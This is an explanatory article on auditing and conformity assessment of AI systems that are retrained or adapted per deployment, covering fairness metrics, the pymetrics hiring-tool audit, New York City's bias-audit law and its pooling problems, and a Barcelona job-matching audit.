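# Auditing and conformity assessment of AI systems that are retrained or adapted for each deployment

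## Why a changing model is hard to audit

An audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that makes or uses it, against criteria set in advance. Regulators, companies and researchers use audits to find out, for example, whether a hiring tool favours one group of applicants or whether a hospital alarm catches the patients it should. Most audits examine one version of a system at one time, but many AI systems change from month to month or have a different version for each customer. A result that is accurate for one version can therefore be wrong for the version that handles the next applicant or patient.

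### Audits, bias tests and conformity assessments

Researchers define "audit" differently. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define it as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation of processes, systems or entities. The survey *AI auditing* (2024) defines it more narrowly, as an evaluation of an AI system, independent of its development, for the purpose of accountability. *Auditing large language models* (2023) takes a broad view, in which the subject may be an AI system, an organisation, a process or any combination of them. The broad view gives auditors more options when a system changes, because an auditor who cannot test every version may still be able to examine how the company makes them.

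Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by their relation to the organisation they audit. Internal auditors work inside the organisation, external auditors are independent parties it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, have no contract with it. Developers use internal audits to find faults before release, though Verma and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the results and do not regard them as independent. Outsiders conduct audits to check compliance with a law, certify a product against a standard, or verify a seller's claims about it.

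A bias test compares a system's outputs for different groups of people, such as the shares of men and women that a hiring tool passes. The tester can use records of real decisions or send the system pairs of invented applicants who differ only in sex or ethnic origin. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor run such a test every year and to publish a summary.

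Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Article 3 of the EU AI Act applies the term to "high-risk" systems, which face the Act's strictest technical requirements. It also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer does with a hiring tool it has bought.

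Providers often assess their own systems. The European Commission's online text of *Article 43*, which gives the rule as first adopted, assigns the assessment of high-risk hiring and education systems to their providers. The provider of a biometric system must bring in a notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to assess products, if technical standards are missing or the provider has not followed them in full. After a successful assessment, the provider puts the CE marking on the system and may sell it in the EU.

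### The shared assumption

All of these procedures assume that the system tested is the one people will later encounter. This is clearest in the rules for manufactured goods. Under the type examination procedure in EU Decision 768/2008, the template for European product laws, a notified body examines a specimen "representative of the production envisaged" and issues a certificate for the type. The manufacturer must then ensure that every product leaving the factory matches that type. This is reasonable for a product like a kettle, which the factory tries to make the same way every time, but a company retrains a model in order to change it.

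Audits of software in use assume that it will behave much the same over time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, observes that New York City accepts a bias audit as evidence for up to a year, which presumes such stability. That assumption may well hold for a system that an organisation builds and runs itself and chooses not to change, but it fits many commercial AI products poorly.

An audit tests a model instance, which is one trained model as it runs for one customer or site at one time. It is hard to know how far the result applies to other instances.

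### Five ways in which instances differ

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) distinguishes variation over time, where one system gives different outputs after an update, from variation across sites, where two copies of what looks like the same system behave differently. Commercial practice produces both in at least five ways.

Periodic retraining means fitting a model again on new or additional data. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) describes a business that expands and gains a much larger and more varied set of customer transactions. The business updates its model to use this data, and the update can change the property that an auditor had measured, such as equal treatment of two groups.

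Some vendors train a separate model for each customer. A seller of hiring tests might use the same code to train one model on data from a bank's staff and another on data from a supermarket's. Cen and Alur stress that models produced by the same training procedure are not guaranteed to behave similarly, and that even models trained on the same data may differ substantially in accuracy and fairness. An audit of the bank's model therefore does not test the supermarket's model.

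Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, to adapt it to a task, site or customer. If two hospitals buy the same model for reading X-rays and each fine-tunes it on its own images, they end up running different models under one product name.

A deployer can also change what a system does without changing the trained model. If a hospital lowers the risk score at which an alarm sounds from 6 to 5, nurses will get more alarms from the same predictions. In systems built on language models, the equivalent settings include the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), content filters and the documents the system can look up. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace support chatbot that receives the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages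 about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and the exchange ends in a formal report. An auditor who tested only the language model would miss most of what produced that report. Neumann and Singh find that many safety evaluations concentrate on the model.

Finally, a supplier may replace the model underneath a product. Many companies build tools on language models that another firm runs, and select a model by its name, called a model identifier. Within a year of Facchini's first audit, in September 2025, providers had retired two of the four models it covered. A company whose tool used either one would have had to switch models, though it had changed nothing itself.

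One product can vary in several of these ways at once. For example, a hospital may run a fine-tuned model that the vendor retrains every year, with an alarm threshold that the hospital chose. The party that makes a change is often not the one responsible for the result, and Neumann and Singh point out that each party can usually see only the components it manages.

### The measures, in one example

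Suppose a hiring tool scores every applicant and passes those above a cut-off. At Employer A, 100 men and 100 women apply. Half of each group are suitable, meaning they would do the job well. The tool passes 40 of the 50 suitable men and 40 of the 50 suitable women. It also passes 10 of the 50 unsuitable men and 5 of the 50 unsuitable women.

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool passes, which is 50 per cent for men and 45 per cent for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's ratio is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90.

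Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The tool's ratio of 0.90 is above that threshold. The rule comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against discrimination at work, has approved a final rule rescinding those guidelines. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the vote was 2–1, on 8 December 2026, and employers remain liable under the Civil Rights Act for practices with a disparate impact, meaning those that fall more heavily on one group. Readers still need the 0.8 threshold to interpret earlier audits.

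The remaining measures concern accuracy:

- Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the system finds. Here the tool passes 80 of 100 suitable applicants, or 80 per cent.
- Specificity is the share of true negatives that it correctly leaves out. The tool rejects 85 of 100 unsuitable applicants, or 85 per cent.
- Positive predictive value is the share of the system's positive results that are right. Of the 95 people who pass, 80 are suitable, or 84 per cent.
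- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable applicants there are 10,000 possible pairs. If the suitable person has the higher score in 8,800 of them, and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.88. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

AUROC depends on how the scores are ranked, not on the cut-off. If Employer A raises the cut-off, fewer people pass, sensitivity falls or stays the same, specificity rises or stays the same, and the AUROC remains 0.88. Two sites can therefore report the same AUROC for a model but have very different pass rates and error rates.

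The two families of measures also need different data. An auditor needs only each applicant's group and result to calculate selection rates and impact ratios. The accuracy measures require the correct answer for each case. Hospitals usually learn later which patients had the disease, but employers seldom find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

### When the population changes and the model does not

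Employer B buys the same tool, with the same model and cut-off. Again 100 men and 100 women apply, but this time only 10 in each group are suitable. Suppose the tool passes each kind of applicant at the same rate as before. It then passes 8 of the 10 suitable applicants in each group, along with 18 of the 90 unsuitable men and 9 of the 90 unsuitable women.

| Measure | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
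| Selection rate, men | 50% | 26% |
| Selection rate, women | 45% | 17% |
| Impact ratio, women | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 85% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value | 84% | 37% |

The unchanged model meets the four-fifths threshold at Employer A but falls well short of it at Employer B, where most of the people it passes are unsuitable. The cause was already present at Employer A, where the model wrongly passed 20 per cent of unsuitable men and 10 per cent of unsuitable women. Employer A had fewer unsuitable applicants, so the difference came to 5 people among the 95 who passed, compared with 9 among 43 at Employer B.

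The example favorably assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but in practice they can change too. Ferrario and Hatherley describe drift as a statistical change after deployment, either in a system's inputs or in the relation between those inputs and the outcome. If one hospital orders a certain blood test for every patient and another orders it only for patients who already look very ill, the presence of a test result is a stronger sign of illness at the second hospital. A model that relies on it may rank patients worse at one of the two.

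A change in the model and a change in the population can look the same in the headline figures, but an auditor with the right records can tell them apart. The auditor can isolate the effect of the model by running the old and new versions on the same cases, and the effect of the population by running one version on cases from two places or periods. Both comparisons require somebody to have kept the old version, or at least its outputs.

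### What an assessor can examine

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) distinguishes audits of an AI system in operation from audits of the supplier's internal controls. It warns that because the methods differ so much, an audit will disappoint the parties unless they agree beforehand on what the auditor will examine. For systems that change, an assessor has four main options for what to examine.

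An instance audit tests the outputs of one model instance. The auditor collects the instance's past decisions, or runs it on test cases, and calculates measures like those above. Cen and Alur argue that an auditor can get this kind of evidence about a particular model's behaviour only with access to the trained model.

A process audit examines the procedure, code and checks a company uses to produce and release model instances. An auditor might ask what data the company accepts for training, which bias test each new model must pass, and what happens to a model that fails. Product law has an older equivalent in a decision published on EUR-Lex, under which a notified body can approve a manufacturer's quality system and then return for periodic audits and unexpected visits. Other procedures in the same decision require tests on random samples or on every product. The AI Act's procedure for assessment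 by a notified body, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, covers both the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation.

An assessor can also examine a set of changes before the provider makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices through the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes that the maker may make without a new submission. EU law has a related rule for learning systems. If the provider planned and documented a change at the first conformity assessment, it does not count as a "substantial modification", the kind of change that requires a new assessment.

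The last candidate is performance in use. Local validation, which means testing a model on data from the site where it runs, would have exposed the trouble at Employer B. Post-market monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence of how a product performs after sale. In the engineering practice that Ferrario and Hatherley describe, software compares incoming data with a reference set, often the current model's training data. When the difference passes a threshold, the operators investigate and may retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

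## The pymetrics audit of a hiring tool that trained a new model for each employer

Process audits matter most when a company produces too many models to test individually, as pymetrics did. The New York company, founded in 2013, sold employers a screening test made of online games and trained models for the particular jobs its clients wanted to fill. It had more than 600 active client engagements between January and October 2020. That year, it paid researchers at Northeastern University to examine the procedure it used to produce the models.

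Tailoring of this kind was common. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, read the websites of 18 vendors whose algorithms screened job applicants. Fifteen offered assessments that they adapted to the client, and eight of those built them from data on the client's past and current employees. Others adapted without data, for example by having an expert decide which traits mattered for a job and weighting the scores to match. Only three vendors (pymetrics, HireVue and PredictiveHire) mentioned the four-fifths rule. The survey covers what vendors claimed in public in April 2019, which may differ from what they did. Raghavan and colleagues also asked, but did not answer, whether a vendor with a separate model for every team would have to audit each one, and how it could.

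### How pymetrics built a model

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), which the auditors wrote with four pymetrics employees, gives the fullest public account of the procedure. A pymetrics job analyst first asked the client what the job involved and how the client measured performance. The client then had 50 to 100 employees who did the job well play twelve games, adapted from psychological studies, that could not be won or lost. Software converted a record of how each person played into numerical features (64 in the version the auditors saw) meant to capture traits such as willingness to take risks.

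A pymetrics data scientist then assembled three sets of players. The "in group" was the client's strong performers. The "out group" came from the company's database of more than two million past players and represented potential applicants. The "bias group" typically had over 10,000 past players who had voluntarily reported their sex and race, with equal proportions from each group that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) distinguishes.

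The model was trained only on the first two sets. It was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes of examples, here the client's strong performers and everyone else. Applicants therefore scored well if they played like the people the client had picked, but a high score did not establish that they would do the job well.

Pymetrics used the bias group to test the resulting model. It normally sorted applicants into three tiers by score: "Highly Recommended" from the 70th percentile up, "Recommended" between the 50th and the 70th, and "Not Recommended" below the 50th. The software tried different combinations of features to find the most predictive and least biased model, measuring bias at the 70th percentile. The data scientist then tested the final model at both the 50th and 70th percentiles. Each sex and each racial group had to have an impact ratio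 above 0.8.

Testing at two cut-offs is a safeguard because a model can pass at one and fail at the other. Suppose a bias group has equal numbers of men and women. With the cut-off at the 50th percentile, 52 per cent of the men and 48 per cent of the women pass, an impact ratio of 0.92. At the 70th percentile, the figures are 34 and 26 per cent and the ratio falls to 0.76, so pymetrics' rules would have barred the model from release.

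If the search found no model that was both accurate and fair enough, the job analyst could go back to the client and choose a different set of employees as examples. If that failed too, pymetrics released no model. Pymetrics also said it retested released models each year on the people who had applied, and replaced any that fell short.

### The cooperative audit

Wilson and colleagues called their work a cooperative audit, in which outsiders examine a willing company's system with privileged access to its code, data and staff. The audit was voluntary. No regulator had to approve the model-building procedure, as the Food and Drug Administration does with planned changes to medical devices. The university and the company signed a contract in March 2020, and the auditors did the testing that summer. They set themselves five questions:

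1. Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to the two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups that the EEOC distinguishes?
2. Did any model use sex or race as an input?
3. Could corrupted or deliberately skewed training data get a biased model past the test?
4. Did the company have checks against careless or malicious staff?
5. Did its assumptions about data, such as how to fill gaps, make the test misleading?

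Pymetrics gave the auditors eight notebooks, which are documents that hold program code together with its results. Its data scientists filled one in for each client model. One notebook was the blank template, and pymetrics drew five at random from client projects of the previous six months. A seventh came from a recent client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The eighth came with the data behind its model, including the players' sex and race, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. After finishing their analysis, they watched a data scientist train, test and release a model to confirm that the notebooks matched what the company actually used.

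### What the auditors found

The auditors answered the first two questions by reading the code. The code calculated the impact ratio correctly for all seven groups. Only the bias group had demographic labels, and the training data contained no obvious proxies for them, such as postcodes.

For the third question, the auditors acted as a client who wants pymetrics to unknowingly approve a biased model. Such a client controls only the in group. It might submit only white men, or have one employee play the games 50 times and pass the results off as those of 50 people. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the report that Wilson, Mislove and their fellow auditors wrote without the company, describes tests with synthetic in groups that contained too many players of one kind, such as white men. No biased model passed these tests unflagged. For some of the groups, the search found a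 model that met the four-fifths rule despite the skewed examples. For the others it found none, and the process stopped.

The code is better evidence for the result than the handful of failed attacks, because every path through the notebook led to the bias test, and that test used players the client had not supplied. The failed attacks alone would be weak evidence, since a cleverer attacker might succeed.

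The answer to the fourth question was weaker. Nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading an untested model. The system that ran the released models did not repeat the test, because its designers assumed that data scientists were trustworthy. Instead, the company required each data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, copy in figures such as accuracy and pass rates, and justify in writing any significant departure from the template. A second data scientist reviewed the notebook and the checklist before release.

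The auditors judged this a reasonable level of assurance. Two people would have to miss a careless error or collude in a deliberate one. The auditors thought it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build hard limits into a notebook that data scientists must be free to adjust. Running the test again at upload seems much easier, since it requires only the finished model and a bias group.

### The tests of missing data

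The fifth question took the most statistical work. Players skip games or lose their connection, which leaves gaps in their records. By default, pymetrics removed anyone who had missed more than two games and filled the remaining gaps with each feature's median across players. This could distort the bias test. If one group has more gaps and plays differently, filling its gaps with the overall median makes the group look more like everyone else than it is.

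Both conditions held. Black players tended to have more missing values than others. Depending on the statistical test, 30 to 47 per cent of the features differed significantly between men and women, and 18 to 33 per cent of the comparisons between racial and ethnic groups showed significant differences.

The auditors then tested how accurately the median filled in missing values. Of the 10,786 players in the bias group, 8,120 had complete records. The auditors deleted between 10 and 50 per cent of the values for each feature in those records and used seven methods to estimate them. The median was the least accurate, and decision trees, which predict a missing value from the player's other values, were the most accurate.

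The auditors also tested whether a poor method of filling gaps in the data would change a model's result. They reran the bias test on the client's model, each time using a different method to fill the gaps in the bias group's data. The model met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, a range that includes both cut-offs pymetrics used.

They also trained new models on data filled by each method, and the two accounts of the audit differ on the results. In the auditors' report, the model trained on data filled by decision trees was the fairest at the 80th percentile, though its sensitivity was 0.68 against the original's 0.75. The model that used a related method, extra trees, was about as fair as the original and had a sensitivity of 0.77. The joint paper is more favorable to the company and states that no alternative outperformed the original in fairness or predictive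 performance. In both accounts, filling missing values with the median had not hidden a violation in this model. The auditors warned that the methods might compare differently on other data, and they had complete data for only one client.

They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, subject to a long list of limits.

### How far the result extends

The process audit supports a claim about every standard model. If each one must pass the test before release, then each had an impact ratio above 0.8 on its bias group at both cut-offs. This conclusion covers hundreds of models the auditors did not inspect, and any the company trained later with the same code and checks. If the auditors had calculated impact ratios for just the seven completed projects, their findings would have covered only those seven models.

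The claim holds only while staff follow the procedure, and it excludes customised work. Clients could ask pymetrics to add or remove features, change the groups it compared, or replace the four-fifths rule with another measure. Wilson and colleagues explicitly make no claim about models built that way. One completed notebook, presumably from the client that had asked for changes, differed greatly from the standard code. A random sample of five projects is too small to show how common such customisation was. Even if 40 per cent of all projects had been customised, a sample of five would contain none about 8 per cent of the time.

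A larger difficulty is that the bias group was not made up of people applying for the job. A model could therefore pass when tested on the bias group and fail on a client's real applicants, just as the hypothetical hiring tool passed at Employer A and failed at Employer B.

The bias group contained only people who had answered an optional survey, and the auditors said they could not directly check how representative it was. Pymetrics put the response rate above 75 per cent and supplied a study of about 40,000 people who had applied to four clients, which found little sign that willingness to answer varied by group. The bias group also reflected the jobs for which pymetrics had recruited before. By late 2020 its models covered a wide range of jobs, in 16 of the 23 major groups in the US government's classification of occupations, but this did not guarantee that the bias group would be representative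 for a new kind of job.

Wilson and colleagues answered that the company's yearly retest on real applicants would catch such failures. This is reasonable, but the retest was outside the scope of their audit. According to the work plan in Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics, the company's internal review typically happened after a model had been live for 12 months. A model that was fair to the bias group but not to the applicants could therefore screen people for a year before the company was due to review it.

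### Payment, secrecy and scope

Pymetrics agreed to pay the university $104,465 for the audit. Alex Engler's Brookings paper *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* raises the general objection that an auditor who depends on clients for income has a reason to please them. Engler nonetheless rated this audit far above one that HireVue had commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA, which examined only the documentation of a single assessment. He pointed out that the more thorough auditors were academics with other sources of income.

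The auditors had expected criticism for being paid, and replied that if people trusted only unpaid audits, few could afford to do them and graduate students would end up working unpaid. They took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before they delivered their findings. Under the contract, pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and could add an account of any repairs it had begun, but it could not edit the report.

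Wilson writes in *Algorithm Audits* that pymetrics did not know in advance which tests the team planned. Yet the work plan, which both sides had agreed, named one of them, a test using training data made up entirely of white men. Pymetrics could have prepared for that test, though not for the auditors' reading of its code. Engler also argues that auditors should generally not assume good faith, but Wilson and colleagues openly did. They trusted that the code and data they received were genuine, and their main check was the live demonstration.

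The two sides had also agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of groups. The auditors defended using the rule on the grounds that US regulators had proposed it. Leaving out combinations is a substantial restriction, because a model can pass for women and for Black applicants and still fail for Black women. According to the joint paper, pymetrics was interested in testing combinations of sex and race, but all parties agreed not to, because a company that chose a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could face a legal dispute.

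The auditors also did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to the job. They said that as computer scientists they lacked the expertise, and they urged pymetrics to publish its validation studies. This gap matters because, as Raghavan and colleagues explain, federal guidelines at the time required an employer to validate a selection test only if it had a disparate impact. If a vendor kept every model above 0.8, which is what the auditors checked, nobody was legally required to find out whether the test worked.

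### The product and its audits since 2020

Harver (2022), another hiring-software company, announced in August 2022 that it had acquired pymetrics. By then, companies in the industry were using the word "audit" loosely. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) found that pymetrics, HireVue and the chatbot maker Humanly used it for three quite different exercises.

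New York City then began requiring a yearly bias audit, which gave vendors a recurring reason to buy one. *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), by the auditing firm BABL AI, covers the same games, which still fed a separate model for each employer and role. BABL AI calls its method a process audit, but it examined a different process from the earlier audit. Pymetrics ran the bias tests itself. BABL AI inspected documents, interviewed staff, observed some of the analysis, sampled the test data and confirmed that a named person was responsible for bias risk. The procedures it lists do not include reading the model-building code or trying to get a biased model past pymetrics's checks.

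The test pooled data from all the models that employers with a New York presence used in 2022. The impact ratio was 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and the product passed. The calculation left out 200,486 people whose sex and race were unknown. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers the tool under Harver's name, so the product was still in use five years after the Northeastern audit.

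Outcomes for real applicants became public only in 2026, when Bommasani, Bana and colleagues published *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. They found 555 models, 42 of which were used by more than one company. With all positions pooled, every racial group they studied met the four-fifths threshold, with a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants.

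They then recalculated the ratios for each position with at least 30 applicants of known race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 10.62% | 25.87% |
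| Asian applicants | 883 | 5.32% | 14.74% |

The Northeastern auditors had vouched for a test on the bias group before release, so these figures do not refute their audit. The figures do show that passing that test was not enough to keep every position above 0.8 in use. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why. The applicants may have differed from the bias group, and some models may have been customised. The cut-offs also differed. Bommasani and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 as a pass, following the company's convention for published results, while the test before release used percentiles.

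Only about 40 per cent of applicants had stated their race, and the researchers had to leave out positions with too few applicants of known race. They think they probably undercounted adverse impacts as a result. An adverse impact does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position separately. Pymetrics already instructed staff to repeat the calculation for every combination of position and location, in a guide to fairness testing that Wilson and colleagues reproduced in 2020.

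## New York City's yearly bias audit for hiring tools

An employer can comply with New York City's bias-audit law by publishing one set of impact ratios that covers applicants to many companies for many kinds of job, rather than separate results for each position. The law, New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, bars employers and employment agencies from screening people for jobs or promotions in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish such audits of commercial products. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began to enforce them on 5 July 2023.

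### What the law and its rules require

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially" to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. An employer that gives a test score 60 per cent of the weight and an interview 40 per cent needs an audit, but no longer needs one if it weights the two equally, even though the model is the same.

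The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the vendor or the employer or have a financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, a vendor may commission an audit for its customers, but only the employer is responsible for making sure one takes place. The company that retrains a model therefore has no duty under this law to have it audited.

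If a tool selects people or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. This goes further than the pymetrics audit, which left out combinations. The rules require no calculations for age or disability.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio then compares these rates. The auditor can do this without knowing the employer's cut-off, so the ratio may not describe the employer's decisions. A company that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could have a good ratio at the median and a poor one at the cut-off it uses.

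The rules set no pass mark. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, based on just 12 women, three of whom scored above the median. DCWP says elsewhere that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although the ordinary laws against discrimination still apply.

An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This limit is a percentage rather than a number of people, so it does little to remove unreliable figures. In the "culture fit" example, a group of four men makes up 2.4 per cent of the sample, so the auditor must report a ratio that one man's score could change greatly. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900.

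Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance.

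The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so 30 days could cost an employer up to $44,000.

### When an employer may use other people's data

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates, which may come from several employers. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. DCWP adds that the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position.

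Auditors may use test data, meaning any data from outside the tool's real use, only when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined that phrase or set standards for test data, but the published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. Auditors may not guess people's sex or race to fill gaps in the data.

Pooling records from companies that use the same model can help to show whether a gap in selection rates is real. If a small company selects 6 of 20 women and 10 of 20 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.6, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

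The difficulty comes when the employers use different models. Suppose now that employer A is a bank, employer B is a supermarket, and a vendor has trained a separate model for each.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio of the less selected sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 (women) |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 (men) |
| Pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

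Both models fall far below the four-fifths threshold, yet the pooled figures show perfect equality, a ratio of 1.0. Each employer can publish that ratio if both supply their records. A third employer that has never used the product could rely on the same ratio, even though the vendor would train another model for that employer.

Pooling can also hide one employer's bias when the other employer has none. Suppose instead that the supermarket is ten times as large and selects 500 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men. Together, the two employers select 530 of 1,100 women and 550 of 1,100 men, which gives women a ratio of 0.96, even though their ratio at the bank is still 0.6.

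Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at neither employer. Say the bank selects 10 per cent of each sex and the supermarket 50 per cent. If 300 women and 100 men apply to the bank, and 100 women and 300 men to the supermarket, the pooled selection rates are 20 per cent for women and 40 per cent for men. The ratio is 0.5 only because more of the women applied to the bank, which selects a smaller share of applicants of either sex.

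Pooling scores creates a further problem because two separately trained models may use different scales. If the bank's model usually gives higher scores than the supermarket's, whether an applicant scores above the pooled median depends largely on where they applied.

The rules allow pooling only among users of the same tool, but they do not define when two models count as one tool. An employer could reasonably object that two separately trained models are two tools and so cannot be pooled. The 2023 audit of pymetrics, however, pooled the product's separate models as if they were one tool.

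### A tool that changes during the year

The rules require a new audit only when the last one is more than a year old, not when someone retrains or reconfigures the tool. If an auditor finishes on 1 March and the vendor retrains the model on 1 April, the employer can apparently keep relying on the audit for another 11 months.

A retrained model is arguably a new tool that needs its own audit before anyone uses it. The law requires that "such tool" has had an audit, and DCWP's definition of the technology requires that a computer choose the inputs or their relative importance, which retraining can change. But the rules don't say how large a change makes a new tool, so the decision falls first to the employer, who may not know that the vendor has changed anything.

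The next yearly audit may not test the new model separately either. The rules do not limit how old historical data may be, and in one of DCWP's examples an employer uses three years of records. If the vendor retrained the model every January, those records would combine the decisions of at least three models. Because the audit then remains valid for a year, some decisions behind the published ratio could be almost four years old. The summary must explain the source of the data, but need not state which versions of the model produced the data or when the vendor last trained the model.

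### How employers and the city have applied the law

Few employers appear to publish audits. *Null Compliance*, as reported by Galdón-Clavell (2026) in *Applied and Filtered*, found that only 5 per cent of 391 employers had posted an audit, and that 96 per cent of the posted audits gave impact ratios above 0.8.

The 5 per cent figure does not measure how many employers obeyed the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially assists" their decisions. An employer without a posted audit may have no such tool, may use one in a way the law does not cover, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which from its website.

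The 96 per cent is no better as an estimate of how many hiring tools are fair. An employer that gets a bad result can avoid publishing it by no longer using the tool or by deciding that the law does not apply. The published audits may therefore be the more favourable ones, and pooling may have improved the results of some. Galdón-Clavell also cites researchers who analysed 116 public audits and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

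The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which the Comptroller published in December 2025. DCWP had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

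DCWP otherwise depended on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about these tools in the period. One reason is that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the agency. Another is that applicants often do not know software has screened them, as the Comptroller's office noted in a statement that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

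DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. For example, it agreed to interview companies and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. This could help with models that change, because an inspector can ask when the vendor last trained the model, which the published summary doesn't have to include.

The city's measures in 2026 have dealt more with enforcement and research than with the content of the audit. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists the rules that took effect in July 2023 as the adopted text. The agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In May, a City Council member proposed an office to handle complaints about unlawful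 uses of AI. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but does not change the audit requirement.

The federal decision to rescind the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule does not remove the city's requirement. DCWP modelled its calculation on those guidelines, but it wrote the full formula into its own rules and never adopted the 0.8 threshold.

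### What an overall ratio missed in Barcelona

Disparities can also go unseen in a single organisation's figures. Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, matches job seekers with vacancies. Its analysts turn each vacancy into search terms, search a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send the employer a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell, of the audit firm Eticas, examined seven stages of this process using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

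The overall result looked fair. Women were 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. In New York's terms, those shares correspond to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The closer study found five disparities:

1. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43 per cent of women and 9.45 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.79.
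2. For full-time jobs, the rates were 9.00 and 11.87 per cent, a ratio of 0.76.
3. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, women had a ratio of 0.77.
4. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than men's. The difference was statistically significant in 12.
5. People over 55 were effectively absent from the data, though people aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force.

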